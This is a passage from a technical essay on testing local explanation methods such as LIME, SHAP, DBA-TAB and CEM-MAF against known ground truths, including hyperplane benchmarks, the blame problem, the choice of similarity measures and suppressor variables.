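A score of 0.64 is hard to judge without knowing what a useless method would get, such as one that returns a random direction each time. The cosine of a random direction with any fixed vector averages 0, so this method's closest-hyperplane similarity is 0. Its best-match similarity is higher because the tester picks the larger of two cosines.

The average of the larger of two numbers is the average of the two plus half the average distance between them. Here the two cosines average 0. The difference between them is the random direction's dot product with n₁ − n₂, a vector of length √(2 + 2 × 0.63) = 1.80. In five dimensions, a random direction's dot product with a vector of length one has an average size of 0.375. The best-match similarity is therefore

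½ × 1.80 × 0.375 = 0.34

A useless method would therefore have a best-match similarity of 0.57 with two features, 0.34 with five and 0.23 with ten. Adding hyperplanes to the rule would also raise this similarity, because a poor explanation would have more hyperplanes to match.

The other natural comparison is an equal mixture of the two normal vectors, which has a cosine of 0.43 with each and almost no weight on the petals. The table also includes four methods that always return one of the exact normal vectors and differ only in the rule for choosing it.

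| What the method returns | Closest-hyperplane similarity | Best-match similarity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vector of the closest hyperplane | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Normal vector of the class-switching hyperplane | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One of the two normal vectors, chosen by coin toss | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Normal vector of the farther hyperplane | −0.63 | 1 | 1.63 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
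| Random direction | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

A gap near zero could come from a method that always finds the closest hyperplane or from one that always blends the two hyperplanes, and only the best-match similarity distinguishes these cases. When the best-match similarity is close to 1, the gap measures how often a method chooses the farther hyperplane. At lower values, the gap also depends on other errors in the explanations.

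The table also shows that closest-hyperplane similarity can favor a less accurate method. A method that always returned the closest hyperplane's normal vector would score 0.10 higher on this measure than a perfect boundary method, even though its explanations would be wrong for about 12% of the flowers in class B.

GLOBAL returns the same vector for every flower, so that vector can be recovered almost exactly from its averages. The larger of the vector's two cosines is 0.454. Each hyperplane is the closer one for about half of the flowers, so an average of 0.403 implies that the smaller cosine is around 0.35. A vector with these cosines lies about 21 degrees from the plane that contains the two normal vectors, so it is close to an equal mixture of them. GLOBAL's low gap therefore means only that its explanation matches both hyperplanes about equally poorly.

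### LIME-ATT and CEM-MAF

Over 50 flowers, LIME-ATT and CEM-MAF had average closest-hyperplane similarities of 0.570 and 0.458. Both are well above a random method's average, which would rarely fall outside the range from -0.13 to 0.13.

Vlassopoulos and colleagues explain the gap the same way for every method, but their explanation can't account for the whole gap for LIME-ATT and CEM-MAF. DBA-TAB's result suggests that the sample contains about three flowers whose closest hyperplane doesn't switch the class, and the picture test used the same 50 flowers. An explanation's cosines with the two normal vectors can differ by at most 1.80, so three flowers can contribute at most 3 × 1.80/50 = 0.11 to the gap. At least 0.04 of LIME-ATT's gap and 0.07 of CEM-MAF's must therefore come from flowers for which the closest hyperplane was the right answer.

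How often the methods leaned towards the farther hyperplane depends on what else was wrong with their explanations. CEM-MAF's average best-match similarity was 0.640, an angle of 50 degrees. Suppose each of its explanations was a blend of the two normal vectors, 50 degrees from one and 79 degrees (a cosine of 0.20) from the other. The two similarities would then differ by 0.44 on each flower whose explanation leaned towards the farther hyperplane, and the gap of 0.182 would mean that 41% of the flowers had such explanations.

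Suppose instead that each explanation was one normal vector plus an error at right angles to both normal vectors, such as a large weight on sepal width. The error shrinks both cosines by the same factor, to 0.64 and −0.40. An explanation that leans toward the wrong normal vector then has a similarity 1.04 lower, so only 17% of the flowers would need such explanations to account for the gap. The table gives both readings for the three methods that fit neither hyperplane well.

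| Method | Best-match similarity | Gap | Flowers matched to the farther hyperplane, if each explanation is a blend | The same, if each is one normal vector plus unrelated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (tabular) | 0.773 | 0.108 | 14% | 9% |
| LIME-ATT | 0.719 | 0.149 | 24% | 13% |
| CEM-MAF | 0.640 | 0.182 | 41% | 17% |

For LIME on the tabular data, the blend is the better assumption because LIME returns a weighted sum of the two normal vectors. The proportions vary a lot between flowers, so 14% is only a rough figure. LIME-ATT probably blends too, but it is also affected by errors from the autoencoder and the annotators, so its true share could be anywhere in the range.

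CEM-MAF may select the farther hyperplane because it is designed to favour adding attributes over removing them (*Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, 2019). A class A flower can leave the class by gaining petal size and colour, which takes it across the colour hyperplane, or by losing petal and sepal size, which takes it across the sepal hyperplane. Only the first change adds attributes, but nearly half of the flowers in class A (about 23% of all flowers) are closer to the sepal hyperplane.

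If CEM-MAF had returned the colour hyperplane's normal vector for every one of these, they alone would have produced a gap of 0.23 × 1.63 = 0.37. The actual gap was half that, so the preference for additions either wasn't strong enough to determine the choice every time or was partly hidden by other errors. It may still account for much of the gap. If so, some of CEM-MAF's low closest-hyperplane similarity reflects a different aim, because adding colour does take a flower out of class A, but not by the shortest route.

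### What the averages cannot distinguish

The same scores could also mean that a method is exactly right for some flowers and no better than random for the others. If a method returned the closest hyperplane's exact normal vector for 46% of the flowers and a random direction for the rest, its average closest-hyperplane similarity would be 0.46. Its average best-match similarity would be 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.34 = 0.64, where 0.34 is the average for a random direction. CEM-MAF's averages were 0.458 and 0.640. If 57% of the explanations were exact, the averages would be 0.57 and 0.72, and LIME-ATT's were 0.570 and 0.719.

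The averages fit a method that is perfect on some flowers and random on others as well as they fit one that is mediocre on every flower. The first pattern is unlikely for either method, and there is particularly little reason to expect it of LIME-ATT. But a user would still want to know which pattern is right, because if a method is exact on half of the inputs, it is worth finding out which half.

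The averages also don't show whether a method went wrong on the same flowers as the other methods. DBA-ATT's gap of 0.067 is smaller than DBA-TAB's 0.092 on the same 50 flowers, but this may well mean that its explanations were worse. If DBA-ATT had matched the closest hyperplane on one of the three flowers where that was the wrong answer, its gap would have shrunk by roughly this difference. The pictures could also have made its explanations less exact on all three.

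### Scoring against the class-switching hyperplane

The simplest fix is to compare each explanation with the class-switching hyperplane. Wang and colleagues already define a neural network's nearest boundary by a change of class. They look for the closest point to the input that belongs to another class. A hyperplane that passes close to the input without changing the class can't satisfy that definition.

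With known hyperplanes, no search is needed. The tester can find the right one for each input in four steps:

1. Move from the input to each hyperplane along its normal vector, and go a tiny distance further.
2. Look up the class of each resulting point with the data rule.
3. Of the hyperplanes for which the class changed, take the nearest. This is the class-switching hyperplane.
4. If the class changed for none of them, record the input as an edge case.

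The flower with a sepal length of 0.4 and a colour of 0.75 stays in class B if it crosses the sepal hyperplane but moves to class A if it crosses the colour hyperplane. The tester should therefore score the explanation for this flower against the colour hyperplane, even though the sepal hyperplane is closer.

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same check for a different purpose in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*. Their algorithm tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's answer. When it finds a piece of the decision boundary, it moves the input onto the hyperplane that contains that piece. If the class changes there, the network fails the test. If the class stays the same, the moved input lies on the hyperplane but outside that piece. Some other point on the piece might still be close enough to the original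 input to matter, so the algorithm returns "unknown". In their main test, on eight networks with 100 images each, it returned "unknown" for 0 to 7 images per network.

The flower rule is simple enough to resolve these unknown cases, because the tester knows exactly where the two hyperplanes meet. It is harder to decide what counts as a correct explanation there. A vector pointing straight at the edge gives the shortest route, but a linear surrogate fitted around the edge could reasonably produce either normal vector or something in between. Only 2.8% of flowers are affected, so it seems best to leave them out of the average and report them separately.

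This correction would probably not change the order of the main methods. An explanation's similarity to the class-switching hyperplane cannot exceed its best-match similarity, so the new average could be at most 0.719 for LIME-ATT and 0.773 for LIME on the tabular data. The new score differs from closest-hyperplane similarity only on flowers whose closest hyperplane doesn't switch the class. With three such flowers, the averages could fall by at most 0.11, to 0.75 for DBA-ATT and 0.80 for DBA-TAB. Both would still score higher than the corresponding LIME methods, but this would not be guaranteed with four such flowers. CEM-MAF's place below LIME-ATT is less certain, because the possible ranges of their new scores overlap.

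The same steps work for any classifier whose boundary is known. *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2020) generates synthetic transparent classifiers of this kind, so the reason for each decision is available by design. A trained network is harder to test because the tester has to search for the nearest point where its output changes. Wang and colleagues run several adversarial attacks and keep the closest point they find. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) describes a search that needs only the model's outputs and generates boundary points far faster than checking a grid.

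That search can also hold certain features fixed, such as a patient's age or height. Limits on features matter for the flowers too, because the closest point on a hyperplane may have a petal length that the program cannot draw. Fromherz and colleagues treat such a case as unknown. It is less serious for a test of directions, since the hyperplane has the same normal vector everywhere. But if no possible flower lies on the relevant part of the hyperplane, the tester should not expect a method to find that part.

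### Reporting each flower separately

Changing the target would remove the penalty for correct explanations, but the new average could still hide that a method was exact on some flowers and random on others. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) raises this problem for a different measure, the share of nearby points that a local surrogate classifies differently from the model. Averaging that error over all inputs would not distinguish a few extremely poor explanations from many mediocre ones. The paper instead lets the user choose the largest acceptable error and counts the inputs whose error exceeds it.

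A tester could do the same with cosine similarity by reporting the share of flowers that score at least 0.9 against the class-switching hyperplane. The imaginary method that was exact on 46% of the flowers would have a share of about 46%, while one that scored 0.64 on every flower would have a share of zero. The 0.9 threshold is arbitrary, so reporting the shares for several thresholds would be better.

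*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, gives the minimum similarity over all inputs as an example of a worst-case measure. The review uses the minimum to judge how stable explanations are, but the same measure would also suit a comparison with known hyperplanes. Because the minimum depends on a single flower, it is mainly useful for finding a case to inspect. For closest-hyperplane similarity, that case could easily be a correct explanation with a score of −0.63.

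The most informative option, which would also have taken little work, would have been to list each of the 50 flowers with its class, its distance from each hyperplane and its explanation's cosine with each normal vector. A reader could then plot the two cosines against each other. Exact explanations would fall at (1, −0.63) or (−0.63, 1), depending on the hyperplane. Blends would lie on the curve between those points, which passes through (0.43, 0.43), and random directions would scatter around (0, 0). The list would also show whether DBA-TAB correctly explained the three or so flowers behind its gap.

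## Whether the truth should come from the data rule or the trained model

If DBA-ATT's weights for a flower match neither hyperplane, the method may have misdescribed the network, or it may have correctly described a network that learned a slightly different rule. Even a list of all 50 flowers would not show which happened. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem.

### A network that departs from its rule

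Akhavan Rahnama finds the blame problem in most ways of testing local explanations, not only in those that use a data rule. A common test deletes the features that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's output changes. In his example, the tester removes the patches covering the bird's body from a photograph of an indigo bunting. The network still predicts a bird, so an explanation that marked the body as important scores badly. But the network may be unreliable on a picture with missing patches. In his view, only tests that take the truth directly from a simple, interpretable model avoid the problem.

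His example for data rules is a small neural network with two input features. The data form four clusters, and within each cluster the rule uses only some of the features. In the top-left cluster, the rule ignores the horizontal feature, but the nearest part of the network's boundary separates points by that feature. An explanation that describes the network correctly will therefore give the horizontal feature a large weight and score badly when judged against the rule.

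The data come from a generator in *OpenXAI*, a software library for comparing explanation methods (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022). Agarwal and colleagues designed the generator to prevent this kind of disagreement, which they worried correlated features could cause. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C closely follows A and D closely follows B. A model can then use C and D and still be accurate, and a correct explanation of it will look wrong to anyone who expects A and B. The generator therefore makes the features independent within each cluster and keeps the clusters far apart. Agarwal and colleagues state a theorem that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the true weights.

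Akhavan Rahnama doesn't give his network's accuracy, so his example does not refute the theorem. But a disagreement like this can occur even when the network classifies every data point correctly. A feature that the rule ignores inside one cluster can still determine which cluster a point belongs to, and therefore which weights apply. If neighbouring clusters contain points of different classes, the network's boundary has to cross the empty space between them, and its direction there may well depend on that feature.

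Sometimes the ground truth itself is wrong. In the Orange Skin data set, the probability of the positive class rises with x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4, and six other features have no effect. The usual ground truth treats the first four features as equally important for every input. If the class changes where the four squares add up to 4, the boundary is a sphere of radius 2, and near the point (2, 0, 0, 0) only x₁ matters for crossing it. An explanation that describes the boundary perfectly there has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the usual ground truth. Akhavan Rahnama objects to this ground truth because it is the same for every input.

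### How closely an accurate model must follow the rule

Vlassopoulos and colleagues offered an answer to the blame problem before Akhavan Rahnama named it. Their network classified 98.75% of the test flowers correctly, so they inferred that its boundary must be very similar to the true hyperplanes. Simple geometry shows how well the accuracy supports that conclusion.

Suppose the data are isotropic, which means that they spread equally in every direction from their centre. The true boundary and the model's boundary are both hyperplanes through the centre, with an angle θ between their normal vectors. In two dimensions, the boundaries are two crossing lines, and the model disagrees with the rule only in the two opposite wedges between them. Each wedge takes up θ of the full turn of 2π, so

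share of disagreement = 2θ / 2π = θ/π

Additional features don't change the result, because only the plane that contains the two normal vectors matters.

| Agreement with the rule | Angle between the boundaries | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.2° | 1.000 |
| 98.75% | 2.25° | 0.999 |
| 95% | 9° | 0.988 |
| 90% | 18° | 0.951 |

In this ideal case, the flower network's boundary could be at most about 2 degrees off. But the true hyperplanes don't pass through the average flower, and fewer flowers lie near a hyperplane further from the centre, so the same number of errors allows a larger tilt. If the standardised flower parameters were normally distributed and all the errors came from tilting one hyperplane, the limit would be 3 or 4 degrees. Allowing for chance raises it to 5 or 6 degrees, because the accuracy figure is based on only 25 errors.

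DBA-ATT's average best-match similarity on the pictures corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees. By this calculation, a tilt in the network could account for at most about a quarter of that angle, which supports Vlassopoulos and colleagues. But the calculation depends on three assumptions that can fail.

One assumption is that the model's boundary is flat. Suppose instead that it zigzags across the true line at 45 degrees, staying within 0.05 standard deviations of it. For normally distributed data and a line through the centre, the model still classifies 99% of the points as the rule does, but its boundary is 45 degrees off almost everywhere. A surrogate fitted to a region several zigzags wide would average them out and recover the true direction. A method that takes the normal vector at a single boundary point, such as the boundary-based saliency map of Wang and colleagues, would almost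 always give a direction 45 degrees off.

The calculation also fails when features are correlated, because the data are then no longer isotropic. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.999, a model that uses only the second will agree with a rule that uses only the first on 98.6% of the data, even though their normal vectors are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of 0. Agarwal and colleagues were worried about this case, and high accuracy doesn't rule it out. It doesn't arise with the flowers, whose parameters are independent.

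The calculation also assumes that the explanation method queries the model only where there are data. Test accuracy does not measure the model's behavior in regions without test inputs, and explanation methods often query such regions. LIME, for example, samples from a normal distribution, which produces flowers with parameters outside the program's ranges. The problem is more serious for pictures, because the flowers vary in only five ways, so almost every possible image is unlike anything in the training set.

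DBA-ATT and LIME-ATT query the CNN on rebuilt images, and only 90% of the test images kept their class when the autoencoder rebuilt them. If a tilt of the boundary caused all of these class changes, the tilt could be as large as 18 degrees, which is most of DBA-ATT's 22. But blurring may equally have caused them by pushing flowers near the boundary across it at random. We can't tell which happened from the CNN's accuracy on the original images.

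Since the program can draw any flower, a tester could measure the direction of the network's boundary in the flower parameters. She could draw thousands of flowers near each hyperplane, rebuild them with the autoencoder, classify them with the CNN and fit a linear boundary to the predicted classes. Vlassopoulos and colleagues don't report such a check, but their tabular test doesn't need one because the methods there explain the class rule itself.

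### Truth from a formula

According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the VXAI review divides tests with a known answer into those that use human annotations and those that use synthetic data. This division doesn't separate the two sides of the blame problem, because a tester can take the truth from the data rule or from a model trained on the synthetic data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, more helpfully divide the tests into annotations, controlled data and white boxes. The image test on the flowers is a controlled-data check, and the tabular test is a white-box check.

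SENECA, the framework that Guidotti introduced in his paper on ground truth for local explanations, can serve as either. Its version for feature weights, SENECA-RC, builds a formula from terms such as powers, sines and cosines, and the formula assigns the classes. By Akhavan Rahnama's account, it calculates the truth for an input in two steps:

1. Find the point on the explained model's decision boundary that is closest to the input.
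2. Take the derivative of the formula with respect to each feature at that point.

When the model is a trained network, SENECA takes the location from the network and the direction from the rule, which is why Akhavan Rahnama thinks it suffers from the blame problem. When the model is the formula itself, the derivative is the boundary's normal vector at the point nearest the input, which is what Vlassopoulos and colleagues want an explanation to recover. In the earlier example of the score 4 − x₁² − x₂, SENECA would therefore give x₁ the larger weight, although x₂ has more effect at the input.

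Akhavan Rahnama tested SENECA on the formula 2x₀ − x₁. He generated 1,000 points with some noise and trained a logistic regression on them. He gives SENECA's ground truth as (1, −1) for every input and attributes this to the formula's constant derivative, but the derivative is (2, −1). The angle between the two vectors is 18 degrees, so a tester who used (1, −1) would give a perfect explanation a cosine similarity of 0.95 instead of 1.

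He prefers to define the truth as each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, because this product varies from input to input and he thinks a local explanation should too. That argument is weak for a flat boundary. The shortest path across it has the same direction from every point on the same side, so an explanation of the boundary should be the same for all of those points.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object to SENECA for a different reason. A feature can have a negative derivative and still contribute positively to the output. Suppose one part of a model's score is 4x₁ − x₁². At x₁ = 3, this part adds 3 to the score, but its slope is −2. SENECA would judge a method that reports this contribution correctly to have the wrong sign. This is a good reason not to test SHAP on SENECA, but it doesn't show that the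 derivative is the wrong ground truth for a method meant to describe the boundary.

### Scores on SENECA

In *Explanations Go Linear* (2025), Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues used SENECA's classifiers as the black boxes, so no trained model could differ from the rule. They were testing their own method, ILLUME. It trains one neural network to produce a separate linear transformation for each input, then fits a single logistic regression to all the transformed inputs. Multiplying the regression's coefficients by an input's transformation gives the weights for that input. Once trained, ILLUME can explain a new input without drawing a new sample.

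The experiment used five generated classifiers for each number of features and 2,048 explained inputs for each classifier. The table shows average cosine similarities with the SENECA truth. The global surrogate is a logistic regression on the original features.

| Relevant + irrelevant features | ILLUME | Global surrogate | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 0 | 0.588 | 0.275 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
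| 8 + 0 | 0.476 | 0.217 | 0.267 | 0.350 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.181 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.133 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.030 |

These scores are far below those on the tabular flowers. Even with four features, ILLUME's score corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees, and with 64 features every method's explanations are nearly at right angles to the truth. Curved boundaries are probably a large part of the reason, since the flower hyperplanes are flat and therefore easier. Piaggesi and colleagues call the classifiers linear, but the global surrogate reproduced only 78% of their decisions with four features, so their boundaries can't be nearly flat.

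The global surrogate's score also depends on a step that Piaggesi and colleagues did not apply to ILLUME's weights. They multiplied the surrogate's coefficients by the input's feature values, which turns slopes into contributions, whereas the SENECA truth consists of slopes. If the features are centred on zero, this reverses the sign of every coefficient whose feature is below average, so even a surrogate with perfect coefficients could score close to 0. ILLUME's lead over the global surrogate may therefore be partly due to this step. Its lead over LIME doesn't have this problem, assuming they used LIME's coefficients without the multiplication.

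Piaggesi and colleagues recognise a similar effect in another part of their experiment, where the classifiers were sets of rules instead of formulas. A plain decision tree fitted to the original features did best, which they had expected because SENECA builds those classifiers from decision trees.

### Coefficients against contributions

Logistic regression is the simplest trained model whose true explanation can be read directly from its coefficients. The six ground-truth scores in OpenXAI compare each explanation with those coefficients, as Akhavan Rahnama explains, so the scores don't depend on whether the regression learned the right rule. Agarwal and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 inputs from each of several real data sets, including HELOC, which has 9,871 records about home equity credit with 23 features.

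On HELOC, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients (a method that averages the gradient along a line from a reference input) all scored a perfect 1.000 on every measure. They could hardly have done otherwise. If p is the probability that a logistic regression outputs and w is its vector of coefficients, the gradient of p is

p(1 − p)w

The average gradient is always parallel to w. Integrated gradients normally multiplies it by the change in each feature, and the result would no longer be parallel to w, so the OpenXAI version presumably omits that step.

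The rank correlation between SHAP's weights and the coefficients was 0.291, compared with 0.946 for LIME. SHAP's scores were almost the same as those of "gradient × input", which multiplies each slope by the feature's value and also had a rank correlation of 0.291. This suggests that SHAP was returning each feature's contribution, as its designers intended, and that the test counted these contributions as errors.

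Carmichael and Scheirer take contributions as the truth. They consider coefficients inappropriate for testing methods such as LIME and SHAP, because those methods are supposed to divide the output among the features. Their white boxes are models whose output is a sum of separate parts, each of which depends on a few features:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_m(x)

The true contribution of a part is its value at the input. The value of a part such as x₁x₂ can't be uniquely divided between its two features, so the matching algorithm adds the explanation's contributions for x₁ and x₂ and compares the total with the value of x₁x₂. If a model combined all its features in a single part, any explanation with the right total would score perfectly, so the evaluation also measures how fine-grained the match is. This kind of test doesn't work directly on an ordinary deep network, because the network mixes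 nearly all its features.

They generated 2,000 synthetic formulas of this type and also trained models with the same structure on real data, including HELOC. One was a generalised additive model (GAM), which fits a smooth curve for each part, and another used a small neural network for each part. They report cosine distances, which the table converts into similarities. The two papers use different models and measures, so only their rankings of the methods can be compared.

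| Method on HELOC | Rank correlation with a logistic regression's coefficients | Cosine similarity with a GAM's contributions | Cosine similarity with an additive network's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.051 | 0.807 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The two methods swap ranks. SHAP also performed best on the synthetic formulas and on all the other real data sets that Carmichael and Scheirer tried.

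SHAP's success follows from Carmichael and Scheirer's definition of the truth almost as directly as the gradient's does in OpenXAI. For a sum of separate parts, exact SHAP gives each part its value at the input minus its average value. Carmichael and Scheirer add the true averages back before scoring, which makes the answer correct, so any remaining error must come from the approximations SHAP uses to estimate the averages. This correction also supplies part of the answer, because the true average contributions would be included in the scored explanation even if SHAP returned zero for every feature. Its cosine similarity could then be high whenever these averages are large compared with the differences between inputs.

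LIME is at a disadvantage for the opposite reason. Carmichael and Scheirer calculate LIME's contributions by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. In the earlier example, the best straight line near x₁ = 3 is −2x₁ + 9, which correctly gives 3 at that point. The multiplication drops the constant 9 and gives −6, so LIME would get the wrong sign even with a perfect local fit. The GAM's curves may have caused many such errors, which would help explain why LIME did so much worse on the GAM than on the network.

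Akhavan Rahnama points to a more general limit of such tests, which is that a method may explain a simple model well and still fail on a black box. Carmichael and Scheirer say that a method that fails on simple models should not be expected to succeed on complicated ones. That is reasonable if the method failed at its own task, but LIME's low score on the GAM isn't clear evidence that it did.

### Truth from interventions

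Miró-Nicolau and colleagues derive the truth from the trained model, even when nobody can read its coefficients. They change one feature and record how much the model's output changes. If the network has learned the wrong rule, the truth reflects that rule, so the tester doesn't need an accurate model.

For tabular data, they used three features, each with 101 possible values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The positive class was the set of inputs for which

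0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

A neural network trained on about 4 million examples reached an F1 score (a measure that combines two kinds of classification error) of 0.98. A feature's importance was the network's original output minus its output after the feature was lowered by one step. There are only about 1.03 million possible inputs, so the changed input is almost always one that could have appeared in training. This is a sensible way to address the problem that a model's behaviour away from the data is arbitrary.

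The main score, SIM, compares each feature's share of the explanation with its share of the truth and adds up the smaller shares. It equals 1 when the shares are identical for every feature.

| Method | SIM |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that gradients do well on tabular data and that LIME does worst. But a change in output over a small step is what mathematicians call a finite difference, the standard way to approximate a derivative:

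f(x) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 · ∂f/∂x_j

The factor of 0.01 is the same for every feature, so it cancels when the weights are converted to shares. The truth is therefore the gradient, apart from a small rounding error, and the test compares the gradient with itself. The gradient's score should have been even closer to 1 than it was.

Four of the other methods measure a different quantity. The researchers ran LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients with zero as the reference value, so these methods estimate how much each feature adds compared with a value of 0. If we consider only the weighted sum in the rule, lowering each feature of the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) by one step gives importance shares of about 38%, 37% and 25%. Lowering each feature to zero gives 63%, 27% and 10%, because the sine curve is steep at first and flattens later. The SIM score between these two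 sets of shares is 0.75, even though both are correct.

If the researchers had set features to zero instead of lowering them by one step, the truth for this weighted sum would have been exactly what SHAP and integrated gradients return, and the gradient would have scored 0.75. The size of the step therefore largely determines how the methods rank. LIME's score of 0.560 may still reflect real errors, but it doesn't separate them from the effect of LIME estimating a different quantity from the one used as the truth.

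The same paper includes tests with larger interventions. When the researchers removed a whole part, such as a wing, from black-and-white silhouettes of birds, the gradient lost its lead, scoring 0.378 against 0.380 for both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. On time series made from the birds' outlines, RISE scored highest at 0.522, compared with 0.442 for LIME and 0.007 for KernelSHAP. RISE masks random stretches of the input and records how the output changes. The data and models also differed, so these results don't prove that the larger interventions changed the ranking.

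### Cosines, ranks and signs

The choice of similarity measure matters as well, even when the truth stays the same. The OpenXAI measures look mostly at the features with the largest weights. Feature agreement is the share of the true top features that the explanation also puts at the top. Rank agreement requires them to be in the same positions, and sign agreement requires the same sign. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that the explanation puts in the right order. The scores on HELOC were:

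| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Pairwise rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.603 |
| Random weights | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.500 |

LIME looks nearly perfect in some columns and rather mediocre in others. SHAP scores below random weights on rank agreement, but it gives the right sign to every correct feature it includes, while random weights get the sign right about half the time. A score of 0.603 also means something quite different for feature agreement than for pairwise rank agreement, so readers need the random baseline to interpret the table.

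Akhavan Rahnama recommends ranks for tabular data because users normally see a list of features sorted by importance. Ranks also allow comparisons between methods whose weights have different units. But they can be too strict when true weights are close together. In the sepal hyperplane, petal length and sepal length have the same coefficient, so they have no correct order. Any tiny error in an explanation will rank one above the other, even though it would hardly change the cosine similarity.

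Signs matter more than ranks for the flowers because the sign of the petal weights shows which hyperplane an explanation matches. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the absolute value of the gradient, which would discard this information. An explanation that matched the wrong hyperplane would score 0.59 using SIM with absolute weights, but −0.63 using cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity ignores the total size of the weights, which is wrong for contributions that are supposed to add up to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also measured Euclidean distance, the ordinary distance between the two vectors. On their synthetic formulas, the relative ranking of LIME and MAPLE reversed between the two measures.

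### Benchmarks that favour their winners

The next table compares the definition of truth in each benchmark with the method that came first.

| Benchmark | Definition of truth | Best method | Does the method aim at this truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular flowers | Normal vector of a true hyperplane | DBA-TAB | Yes |
| OpenXAI, logistic regression | The model's coefficients | Gradient methods | Yes, and the match is exact |
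| Carmichael and Scheirer | Value of each part of a sum | SHAP | Yes, after a correction that uses the true averages |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tabular | Change in output after one small step | Gradient | Yes, almost exactly |
| Piaggesi and colleagues, SENECA formulas | Derivative at the nearest boundary point | ILLUME for up to 32 features | Not directly |

In four of the five tests, the best-scoring method is designed to estimate the quantity that the tester chose as the truth. The same is true in XAI-Bench, where SHAP and its variant SHAPR came closest to the true Shapley values. Taking the truth from the model avoids blaming an explanation method for the model's errors, but it doesn't make the test neutral between methods, because the tester still has to decide which property of the model an explanation should report.

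The gradient of a logistic regression gives the coefficients by algebra, so its perfect score in the table shows only that the software works. DBA-TAB's search or fit could have failed, so its score of 0.998 is evidence that the procedure works on flat boundaries.

Comparisons between methods with the same aim can also reveal estimation errors. With enough sample points, LIME's version for continuous features should recover the direction of a logistic regression's coefficients almost exactly, so its rank agreement of 0.682 on HELOC suggests noise or poor settings. Carmichael and Scheirer found that SHAP's errors grew as they added features and interactions. Exact SHAP would match their ground truth, so this growth shows how much error its approximations add.

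SENECA would be a harder test of the boundary methods than the flowers were. Its ground truth is what these methods are designed to find, and its boundaries are curved. Piaggesi and colleagues didn't test DBA-TAB, LocalSurrogate or any other method that samples around the nearest boundary point. If such a method scored well with four features but fell towards zero with 64, as ILLUME did, then much of its success on the flowers would be due to their having only two flat boundaries and five features.

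## Whether hyperplane coefficients measure importance

A method that scores 1 in a hyperplane test has recovered the coefficients exactly, but a reader may still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that even an ideal classifier can give a large weight to a feature that carries no information about the class. The paper was written for brain researchers, who often took a large weight on an electrode as a sign that the brain activity of interest was present there, an inference that could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

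### A feature that only cancels noise

Their simplest example has two measurements. One contains the signal and some noise, and the other contains only the same noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose x₁ is the class, +1 or −1, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and x₂ is the same noise alone. Predicting the class from x₂ alone is no better than guessing, while the sign of x₁ matches the class 84% of the time. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the noise and leaves the class, so the best hyperplane is x₁ − x₂ = 0, with coefficients (1, −1).

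If x₁ is 1, for example, the input could be in class +1 with no noise or in class −1 with noise of 2, and the value of x₂ distinguishes the two cases. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the class by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, so it gives sex a weight. A clinician seeing this weight might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

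They therefore propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. In the two-measurement example, the features' covariances with the class are 1 and 0, so the association vector is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the hyperplane coefficients (1, −1) is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. A method that returned (1, −1) would score 1 against the coefficients and 0.71 against the association vector, while a method that returned (1, 0) would score 0.71 against the coefficients and 1 against the association vector.

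A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means differ only in x₁, but the best weights are (1, 2), whose cosine similarity with (1, 0) is 0.45. The covariances they chose imply that adding x₂ cuts the error rate from about 7% to about 1%, so x₂ gets its weight because it improves classification.

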